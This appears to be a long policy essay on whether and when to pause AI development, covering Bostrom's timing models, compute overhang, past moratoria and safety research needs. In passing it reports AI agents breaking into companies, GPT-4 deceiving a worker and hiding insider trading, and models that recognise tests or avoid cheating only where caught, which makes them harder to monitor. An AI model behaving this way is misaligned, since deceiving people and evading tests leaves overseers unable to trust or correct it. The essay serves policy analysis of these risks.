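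In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives and 25% for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. At the 5% rate, the following five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause therefore often ends when the decline in risk slows, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Those durations come from the assumed lengths of the phases, which nobody has yet been able to measure.

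Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk, now 50%, falls by 5% a year until then. The best plan in Bostrom's model is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists and launch at a risk of about 20%. If the decision-maker could also speed up development, it would be best to build AGI at once and still pause for 1.3 years. The launch would carry a higher risk, about 26%, but come five years sooner. If the starting risk were 80%, speeding up would not bring the best launch date forward.

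Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for pausing once AGI is built is stronger than the case for hurrying to build it. Researchers will almost certainly learn something from the finished system that they could not have learned earlier, and company leaders or officials can choose to pause even if they have little control over when AGI arrives. Hurrying makes sense only if the burst of safety progress during the pause would be just as large without years of preparation beforehand. If researchers need those years to develop the tests and containment methods they will use on AGI, hurrying would waste much of the pause.

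The model also assumes that the system can cause a catastrophe only when somebody launches it, but OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July while OpenAI was still testing them. Bostrom considers a scenario in which the death rate doubles once AGI is available, and finds that this shortens the best pause. But he treats the extra danger as a constant added risk to individuals, such as death from war or new weapons. That is different from the risk that a system could escape during the pause and kill everyone. Building a system capable of this sooner would leave less time to prepare for it.

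### Letting test results set the date

All these calculations assume that the system's risk is known. Bostrom's last model drops that assumption. When AGI arrives, the risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker considers each equally likely. Researchers then reduce the risk in the same phases as before and run a new test each time they cut it by another fifth. A system with a 40% risk of catastrophe has a 40% chance of failing the test.

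The first test would come about two months into the pause. By then the average of the seven possible risks would have fallen from 50% to 40%. If the system passed, the decision-maker's estimate of the risk would drop to about 24%, because safer systems pass more often. If it failed, the estimate would rise to about 64%. A single pass is weak evidence, since a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, but repeated tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one.

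The best plan is therefore a policy for responding to the results rather than a fixed date. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that, if AGI is available now and later progress is slow, this policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years when the system's true starting risk is 1%, and 8.9 years when it is 99%.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the delay. Averaged over all seven possible risks, it lengthens the wait in that scenario from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety progress stays faster in the later years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. The policy is better than the best fixed date in both cases because it stops people from waiting years for a system that was fairly safe from the start.

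These gains depend on tests that reveal the true risk. A system that recognised a test and behaved well until it was over would pass however dangerous it was, and each pass would add to the decision-maker's false confidence. The gains also depend on decision-makers being willing and able to act on the results, which Bostrom calls crucial. A company that will launch on a fixed date regardless of the results gains no protection from this policy, so somebody needs the power to stop the launch. The model therefore supports having a release gate, but it does not specify who should control the gate.

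### Would people accept the bargain?

One objection starts from Bostrom's footnote that the risk of failure can also stand for the expected share of the population that the launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each would yield an average of 42 years per person. That is slightly more than the 40 they have now, so the now-or-never calculation would count the launch as an improvement. Almost everyone would call it an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares about humanity's future should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild.

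Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, and that his later models add considerations it ignores. He has also suggested that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. The first reply deals with the 97% figure but not with the underlying problem, because in the 9.5-year example, launching at a 19% risk scores the same as killing 19% of humanity for certain. The second reply might excuse a government that failed to stop a launch, but it is a weaker defense for the company that carried it out.

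Another objection is that people want more than additional years for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects disbelief, and doubts that many would accept even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but his broader point is sound. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. That leaves out people who simply want humanity to continue, and since they exist now, even a person-affecting view could count what they want.

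Defenders can answer that most people show little concern for the distant future. Governments spend far more on today's voters than on people who will live centuries from now. But people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction, and even modest concern lengthens the delay they would accept. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their expected years to make humanity's survival more likely. In the main example they would wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to just under 7%.

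Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while keeping a way to disown the conclusion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does say that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and it lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is advice, and readers will probably remember it longer than the assumptions behind it. Bostrom also expresses more confidence in the PDF than in the online text. In the PDF he writes that it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, while online he says only that this "becomes plausible".

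The strongest moral argument for haste concerns the people a delay would hurt most. Under the formula, someone with 10 years left to live would want to launch once the risk fell to about 50%, which in the main example means almost immediately. Someone with 60 years left would wait 13 years, until the risk was about 14%. People in pain or poverty also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should favor an earlier date.

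Bostrom rejects the view that a person who has lived about 70 years has already had most of what life can offer. On that view, a launch would endanger the young while offering the old little, which would justify a much longer wait. He argues that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because so many old people are ill or lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

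Even so, the old, sick and poor benefit from an early launch only if they receive the treatments. In the model, everyone gets the 1,400 years. If the first treatments went only to the rich, everybody else would share the danger and get little in return, and concern for the worst off would become a reason to decide who will get the treatments before launch. Bostrom says his paper doesn't cover questions about who benefits, except those tied to the launch date.

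People with such different interests would also need a way to choose a date together. Haggstrom accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could hold a worldwide vote. Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper.

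## Could a delay make things worse?

The calculations so far assume that everybody waits and that the wait ends on the best date, but a real delay might meet neither condition. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most involve one of four dangers: development could move to less careful people, chips and methods could pile up and allow a sudden jump in AI capability, a temporary halt could become permanent, or governments could abuse the powers they needed to enforce it. Campaigners can also do damage by winning a pause too early or predicting a disaster that doesn't happen.

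People who think AI is very dangerous have the most reason to take this list seriously, since they have the most to lose from a pause that fails.

### Leaving the work to others

When only some developers stop, the effect on safety depends on how much more dangerous the others are and how much more likely they become to build superintelligence first. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of building it first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does. Its only rival has the remaining 20% chance, with a 40% risk. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 24%.

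The careful company could pause for a year and cut its own risk to 15%. If that raised the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, the overall risk would fall to 22.5%, but if it raised the rival's chance to 60%, the overall risk would rise to 30%. The pause lowers the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below 36%.

A company could limit how far it falls behind its rivals by making the pause a trial. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one company stops training more capable models and resumes if the others do not follow. In the meantime, its staff work on alignment and products, so the company keeps its people and continues to earn money. But it would be hard to decide when the trial has failed. Irving notes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals will do, and a rival's half-hearted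 response would provide mostly ambiguous evidence.

If governments impose the pause, they will probably want to exempt their armed forces. Bostrom expects such an exemption to shift work toward destructive uses, weaken public oversight and make a coup easier, and he thinks military developers might be worse at alignment. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a similar exemption in 1963, when they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. The two superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

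That treaty still gave the public much of what it wanted, because radioactive fallout dropped sharply. A military exemption from an AI pause would offer no similar benefit to people who fear a loss of control, since an AI agent can escape from a military laboratory as well as from a commercial one. But the armed forces would need the same scarce chips as companies, so an agreement could at least cap how many they used.

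### How an overhang builds up

An overhang is the stock of unused chips and methods that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump when the halt ends. Suppose governments forbid any training run larger than today's largest for five years, but let companies keep buying chips to run the models they already have. Available compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and without a halt the largest training run would grow with it.

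| Years from now | Largest run without a halt | Largest run with a five-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 39 | 1 |
| 5 | 98 | 98, as soon as the halt ends |

Research on methods could make the last step much bigger. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year, the first run after the halt would be equivalent to one 3,125 times as large as the last run before it.

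Even so, the halt never makes AI more advanced on a given date than it would otherwise have been. Society loses the chance to learn from the weaker models in between before it meets a much stronger one, but it gains five years of safety research. In Bostrom's main example, where the risk falls by a tenth each year, five years would bring a 50% risk down to about 30%. The jump in capability after the halt would have to multiply that remaining risk by about 1.7 to cancel the gain. That might happen if researchers had spent the halt studying models that had little in common with the new one.

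A jump on this scale would also require the companies to keep buying chips at the old rate while unable to train bigger models on them. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, they would end the halt with less than eight times as much compute as they started with. They would then have to take chips away from paying customers and link them for a run far larger than any their engineers had managed. The extra compute would also have to make the model more capable without a long wait for better training data.

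A sudden jump in the size of training runs would also require regulators to lift the whole restriction at once. They could instead let the largest permitted run grow tenfold a year. If chip capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the gap between the permitted size and the possible size would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in a little over three years. Companies would build several intermediate models in that time. This plan works only if the agreement lasts until the gap has closed. If it collapsed earlier, whoever owned the chips could use them all immediately.

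### Limiting chips as well as training

A limit on chip production would keep the stockpile from growing. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) describes a "hardwired" pause that he worked out with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and make "inference-only" chips instead, which can only run approved models. After five years, the world would have no more training chips than it started with, and probably fewer, because some would have failed.

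The factories would still exist, though, and if they had kept expanding at the old rate and could switch back immediately, they would need only about nine months to make 98 times the original stock of training chips. The overhang would then be in factory capacity instead of data centres. In practice, engineers would need time to design and test new training chips, and inspectors can monitor a few advanced factories more easily than data centres all over the world. But somebody would still have to control how quickly factories resumed making training chips.

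Algorithmic research is harder to limit than chips. Carlsmith points out that outsiders have more trouble monitoring it, and that its advances make any compute that escapes the restrictions more powerful. Krueger believes governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Suppose he is right, and better algorithms double what each chip can do every year. After ten years, the missing 0.1% could do as much as all the world's chips could at the start. A short pause could still work with some chips missing, but a long one would need limits on research too.

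### Would development ever restart?

Bostrom's list also includes a brief moratorium that becomes permanent, which he calls a "permaban". In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the pseudonymous writer wolajacy gives an economic reason to expect this. If AI improves mainly by using more compute, its progress depends only on growing investment and on Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. Investment in turn depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment. If it stopped, it would be hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, and concludes that humanity should go ahead while it can.

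The argument that investment would collapse conflicts with the argument about overhang, because chips pile up only if companies keep buying them. An opponent of pausing can fear either outcome, but a severe collapse in investment would leave few chips to pile up.

A slump would also differ from a permanent ban because it would delay AI rather than end it, though a long delay matters a great deal to people who would die during it. Suppose AI companies' spending held steady and the price of compute halved every two years. They could buy 98 times as much compute after about 13 years, instead of five. If their spending fell to a tenth of what it is now, it would take about 20 years. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since chipmakers need investment to keep improving their chips.

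Earlier investment booms give some support to that milder view. *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (Kedrosky, 2026) compares the AI boom to those in canals, railways, electrification and fibre-optic cable. Investors usually spent more than they could justify and lost enormous sums, but what they built often proved useful in the long run. The comparison is imperfect because AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a slump would leave less behind than a railway crash did. Investors in the earlier booms also knew that the law would let them try again.

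Momentum could also fade without a pause. Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, reported at the end of November that the AI market was "nosediving" because investors had decided that spending on data centres and equipment was unsustainable. Cahn, an investor, was seeing AI capabilities jump at the same time. Falling share prices take a while to affect research budgets, so his report is weak evidence about the effects of a long slump. But it suggests that a government cannot preserve momentum just by refusing to pause.

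Three weeks before wolajacy's essay, the researcher Katja Grace argued the opposite in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She wrote that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, because its supporters would hardly forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as they think. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of underregulation, but admits that the fear of never restarting seems so odd to her that she may be missing something.

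Whether the harm from a delay is minuscule depends on whose lives count. On the impersonal view, which counts future people as much as those alive today, even a century's delay is short compared with the future that might follow. On the person-affecting view, which focuses on people alive today, a 50-year halt could mean the loss of up to about three billion lives, roughly the expected loss from a 40% risk of extinction.

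The chance of restarting matters on either view. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%, and suppose a world without superintelligence is no better than extinction, which is an even harsher assumption than wolajacy's. Going ahead now has a 70% chance of success, while pausing has an 80% chance if development restarts. Pausing is therefore the better choice if the chance of restarting is above 87.5%. Someone who thought life without superintelligence would still be worth having could accept a lower chance of restarting.

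Grace is probably right that people would remember what they had given up. But a restart would also need political consent, and voters may dislike AI for reasons unrelated to safety. Krueger reports that 40 of the 41 data-centre ballot measures in the November 2026 midterms went against the industry. He reads the elections as support for a pause on AI itself, which he wants to be indefinite. But proof that a model was safe would not change the minds of any voters who were mainly worried about electricity bills.

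### What happened to earlier moratoria

Governments and scientists have halted other technologies, with varied results.

| Restraint | What happened |
|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists lifted most of it in 1975 and adopted safety rules |
| US funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The government lifted it in 2017, once it had a process for reviewing them |
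| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Still in force in 2025 |
| New nuclear plants in Wisconsin, 1983 | The state repealed it in 2016 |
| Human cloning to produce a child, from 1997 | Many countries ban it, and nobody has proved that a cloned person exists |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built a vast weapons programme |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different organisms) that might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, the laboratories did. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, researchers agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. This is the best precedent for a pause that ends when safeguards are ready. But it covered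 a few kinds of experiment in a small field with hardly any commercial products, and the scientists who had asked for the halt helped decide when it should end. AI companies would lose far more by stopping than those laboratories did, and rivals that cheated would have far more to gain.

The nuclear cases are less encouraging, because a condition on building new plants worked as a ban. California's law bars new plants until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of spent fuel permanently, and Wisconsin's law had a similar condition. Almost half a century after California acted, the federal government still had no permanent site for the fuel, and neither the states nor the power companies could meet the condition by themselves. Wisconsin changed its law to allow new plants, although the condition had never been met. A readiness condition for AI could also work as a ban if it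 depended on an institution with no duty or incentive to act.

Utilities nearly stopped ordering reactors even in states without bans, so these laws do not show that moratoria caused nuclear power's decline in America. The industry's later troubles do somewhat support wolajacy's point about momentum. After decades in which Americans built almost no reactors, the Vogtle plant in Georgia added two in 2023 and 2024. They were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

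Restraint on human cloning has lasted since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, even though no binding worldwide treaty forbids it and researchers in China had cloned monkeys by 2018. But few people want a clone, most cloned embryos die, and no army or company would gain much from cloning people. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui had more to gain when he broke a closely related norm. In 2018 he announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should try this yet, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

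None of the peaceful technologies had as much money or military value behind it as AI. Biological weapons are closer in military value, and restraint on them failed because of secret cheating, not because it lasted too long. For AI, evasion is therefore at least as serious a worry as a permanent ban. In the one recent American halt, in June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for just twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

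### The powers needed for enforcement

Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause would require a strong control apparatus and push the future in a more totalitarian direction. How strong it would have to be depends on what officials needed to monitor. The largest training runs now take place in huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But if better methods halved the number of chips needed for a given model every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, few enough to fit in one room. In Bostrom's extreme case, dangerous models eventually run on consumer hardware, and officials would have to monitor ordinary people's computers or give up enforcing the pause. A pause of a year or two would therefore need much less intrusive powers than one lasting decades.

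Ending a pause safely also requires power. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves another step once it is safe enough. Inspectors could enforce a red light largely by tracking chips, but to give a green light they would have to understand the new system in detail. Carlsmith thinks an international body would struggle to do that unless its member countries shared their algorithms and other secrets, which could centralize AI development in one institution.

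Officials who can only block new systems have less power to abuse, but they have no good way to end the halt. Giving them the means to approve new systems makes a permanent ban less likely, but it also gives others more reason to try to capture their institution.

Enforcing a delay could also start a war. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under such a policy, a false accusation of cheating could get people killed, and the accused country might strike first.

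Supporters of a delay can reply that a state with the power to inspect chip factories is less frightening than one whose obedient AI has replaced its soldiers and police. The comparison is fair if the inspectors' powers are narrow, can be reviewed by courts, and expire unless lawmakers renew them. It is much weaker if the government enforces the pause on everyone else while its own military keeps developing the AI.

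### Warnings that come too early

People who have sat through a pause that seemed pointless may refuse another when they need it. Bostrom's scenarios, in which safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists, illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose the public would tolerate only one two-year pause. If governments used it before AGI arrived, while the risk was falling by 5% a year, it would remove about a tenth of the risk, compared with about half if they saved it until AGI had just arrived.

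It is therefore probably best to pause late, but waiting is risky because developers might not recognise AGI when they had it, and a weaker system might cause a disaster first. The public might also accept more than one pause, and an early, limited one might give regulators useful practice.

Bostrom worries that if people ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they will stop listening to whoever made those calls. The calls of 2023 are a partial test of this. *La pausa de la inteligencia artificial es una buena idea* (Dans, 2026) notes that they went unheeded, but that did not discredit the idea for long. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh.

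The 2023 open letter probably benefited from giving no date for a disaster, because a specific forecast that fails is easier to use against the person who made it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, cited the forecast in an interview with The New York Times while dismissing predictions of AI doom as unscientific and unconstructive, according to a Chinese digest of the interview, 凤凰网's *黄仁勋最新访谈* (2026). A mistake about radiologists is poor evidence about extinction, and Huang's company profits from the AI boom, but the missed forecast is still damaging because it is easy to remember.

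Warnings about AI also stir up opponents, apparently even without a call for a pause. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes a wave of online attacks in September on people and groups who warn about AI. He found industry insiders and political organisations promoting the attacks, and says their arguments had won over several politicians and the White House. The trigger was a resignation that went viral, so campaigners who avoided the word "pause" would probably have faced much the same reaction.

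Campaigners for a pause can better protect their credibility by tying their warnings to evidence instead of dates. A campaigner who says that governments should pause if a model is caught sabotaging its developer's safety tests hasn't predicted when that will happen, so a year without such an incident doesn't discredit the warning. Campaigners should also say which results would count against a pause, and accept those results if they arrive.

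## What would the extra time be used for?

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. To make his case, Sanders quoted Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, on how OpenAI's rogue agents had organised themselves in July. Patel replied by asking "Pause to do what?" and said that pausing right then would make an AI takeover more likely.

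It was a fair question, because Sanders had not said how long the pause would last or what would end it, as The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* (2026) points out. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel thought a worldwide halt would be hard to sustain and would create a compute overhang. If the halt then collapsed, companies could rush through the most dangerous stage of development. Patel would support a pause later, when AI was about to start building its own successors very quickly, to make sure those systems were "well monitored, robustly aligned, and capable enough to align their successors".

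His objection depends on how far away that moment is. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. If the shorter forecast is right, the pause he would support is nearly due. Preparations would have to start even sooner because, as *AI pause the case for ASAP* points out, nobody can stop development at the precise second they decide it matters.

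### A year or two, or more than a decade

Amodei wrote in September that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying them to learn about alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models, he wrote, can teach researchers an almost endless amount. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants to gain that time by slowing development, but in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

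Amodei probably underrates what researchers could have learned in 2023. *We're Not Ready*, an essay from that year, argued that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models. In a test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Later that year, researchers put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated investment portfolio and found that it would trade on an illegal tip and then hide the reason from its manager. But these were brief, staged episodes, and nobody could have watched 1,200 agents organise themselves in 2023 because no agents could do it.

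Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks a year or two is far too short. He expects developers to need several halts on the way to superintelligence, some of them to restart a training run with a different design. Five four-month halts alone would take 20 months. He also worries about misaligned systems that hide their faults until it is too late. He thinks even a decade would probably not be enough if people did all the research themselves, but he finds it plausible that the problem could be solved in a few years with a large workforce of trustworthy AI systems doing research.

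His colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that many years of slower progress are necessary, but his target is stricter than Amodei's was in September. Lifland wants the risk to be very small and researchers to be highly confident that it is. Suppose the risk is 20% and halves every year. Two years would cut it to 5%, but reaching 0.1% would take nearly eight. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree about how fast research moves and still disagree about how long to wait.

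In November, though, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", which is much closer to Lifland's target. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without arguing for it. Kokotajlo's figure of a decade is also a personal judgement.

Amodei's proposals might not even gain the year or two he asks for. One is a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. Amodei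 would let a regulator lengthen the waiting period substantially, but it would have to be much longer to gain a year.

### What makes safety research advance

People also disagree about what safety research needs most. It could be calendar time for people to think, run experiments and check each other's results. It could also be access to more capable models, or AI systems that do the research themselves. Each answer supports a different date for a pause.

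| What safety research needs most | Best time to pause | What a pause today would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Any time before the danger arrives, so early is safest | As much as a later pause of the same length |
| Access to capable models | Soon after a new kind of model appears | A lot at first, then less as researchers exhaust what current models can teach |
| AI labour | When AI researchers are skilled and trustworthy | Little, unless today's AI can already do much of the work |

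Amodei's argument is mostly about access. Kokotajlo relies on AI labour, but he also wants years to make that labour trustworthy. Bostrom's model, in which safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists, combines access with AI labour.

The field's history gives some support to the first answer. Training models on human ratings, the method that made ChatGPT possible, grew out of work that Paul Christiano and his colleagues published in 2017. They tested it on video games and simulated robots, years before anyone had a capable chatbot. Early work can be very useful, although Christiano's team could not have known how the method would fail in much stronger systems.

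Access to stronger models clearly matters for research, but the need for it is a weak argument against a short pause today. Companies would still have their current models, which researchers are far from understanding. The argument gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, as more of the remaining questions concern systems that nobody has built.

The main argument for using AI labour is that more safety research could be done during a pause. Suppose today's researchers would need 30 years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. A two-year pause now would cover a fifteenth of the work. If AI later made this research ten times as fast, a two-year pause then would cover two-thirds of it. But AI would also speed up capability research, so the gain depends on holding that research back when it is most tempting to continue. The AIs doing the safety research would also have to be honest, because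 dishonest ones could produce persuasive but false results faster than people could check them.

Kokotajlo proposes building trust in AI systems in stages. Independently trained systems would first monitor one another while human teams tried to defeat the monitoring. Developers would then use better data and training to make expert-level AI that was honest in most situations, though perhaps not all. They would wait until then to put vast numbers of these systems to work on methods for aligning smarter AI. The first two stages have to happen before AI labour can be trusted, so they need calendar time whatever happens later.

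Some critics of a pause think research also depends on finding the problems that appear when many people use a new system, and they worry that a halt would prevent this. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay against lobbying for a moratorium, helped to popularise this argument. Patel (2026) offers a more constructive version in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. He supports Amodei's waiting period but would require companies to release the new model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He thinks this would help developers improve alignment by trial and error, and alert the public and governments to what AI can do.

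Patel argues that if the best models are too dangerous to release, as some people say, they are also too dangerous to build their successors. He compares keeping them for internal research to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park. The comparison is fair for a model that might act against its developers, but less convincing for one that obeys them and would also help a terrorist make a bioweapon, because terrorists normally cannot use an internal model. Public use also might not reveal the failures that matter most, because customers do not ask a model to train its successor and so give it no chance to sabotage the work.

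Some of the useful work requires no new discoveries. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He was speaking for himself in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Without that protection, he argues, China could steal the most advanced system while it was rapidly improving, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. This is one of the best answers to "Pause to do what?", because security engineers can start today and outsiders can test whether they have succeeded. Better security also makes a later pause more practical.

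But companies would not necessarily spend the extra time on safety. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that their calls for slower progress may be sincere but points out that a delay would also suit their own strategy. Irving's version of a pause, in which capability researchers move to alignment and product work, would give safety at least some of their time. The number who move to safety could matter more than the length of the pause. If a company had 1,000 researchers, 100 of them working on safety, and half the others joined the safety team for a year, that team would work more hours in the year than the original 100 would in five, although the newcomers would need time to learn the field.

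### How fast safety knowledge is growing

METR can measure how quickly AI's capabilities grow, but there is no agreed measure of progress in making AI safe. Models that misbehave less in tests may be better aligned, or they may have become better at recognising tests. The best available evidence is therefore what researchers report about particular methods.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that alignment was not keeping pace with capabilities and that researchers were quickly losing the ability to monitor models, according to *AI 185 preference cascade*, a weekly newsletter. To monitor its models, OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning they write out before they act. The newsletter judged that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in everyday use but was substantially harder to monitor, and that Astra avoided cheating where it expected to be caught.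 If so, users would see fewer problems while OpenAI became less able to find the ones that remained.

Christiano expects that scoring AI's work better and fixing the ways models cheat on it will help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has a better-than-even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together might do better. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But many of the current approaches depend on people or trusted AI systems recognising bad behaviour, so they could easily fail together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

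Safety research would have to accelerate to keep up with capabilities. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, so a safety team working at its old pace has about half as long to study each new level of capability. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, cautions that Anthropic, which is about to sell shares to the public, gains from appearing to accelerate. Even allowing for that incentive, nothing in these reports suggests that safety research has sped up as much.

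Whether this justifies a pause now also depends on how close the danger is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 through a rapid feedback loop at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, which makes sense if safety researchers will probably have many more years anyway. But a 20% chance is high enough to justify finishing the security work and designing a pause now.

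### What governments have done with the time since 2023

AI laboratories did not pause in response to the 2023 open letter, but governments still had more than three years to prepare for stronger AI. Governments can do considerably more now than they could then.

| Task | Early 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | No dedicated government body | Specialist institutes in several countries, including the US and Britain |
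| Require safety reports | No law aimed at frontier models | Laws in the EU and some US states |
| See inside a company | Mostly what the company chose to show | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with its consent |
| Take a model off the market | Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy | The US withdrew Anthropic's best models for twenty days |
| Exchange warnings with China | No dedicated channel for AI | The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline |

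Embedded evaluators and the hotline are very recent. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic began working with the evaluators after his September essay, and that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry.

Governments could already block an AI product in 2023, as Italy did, but they have made less progress in judging when they should. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomes the American action in June as proof that a government can halt a model. He thinks that precedent matters far more than the reason for it, which he calls "boneheaded". The precedent is useful, but it does not show that the government is ready to decide when a potentially dangerous model is safe.

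Most of these changes followed shocks. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year the US had issued an executive order on AI and Britain had held an international summit and founded its testing institute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The next burst of changes came in 2026, after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and a widely publicised resignation from Anthropic. *AI 185 preference cascade* said in September that it suddenly seemed less crazy to think Congress might ban superintelligence.

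California is the best example of a government passing an AI safety law without a disaster to prompt it. In September 2024 its governor vetoed a broader bill and asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and he signed the narrower law that September. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so when ChatGPT appeared, legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already negotiating. Even so, those rules did not begin to apply until August 2025.

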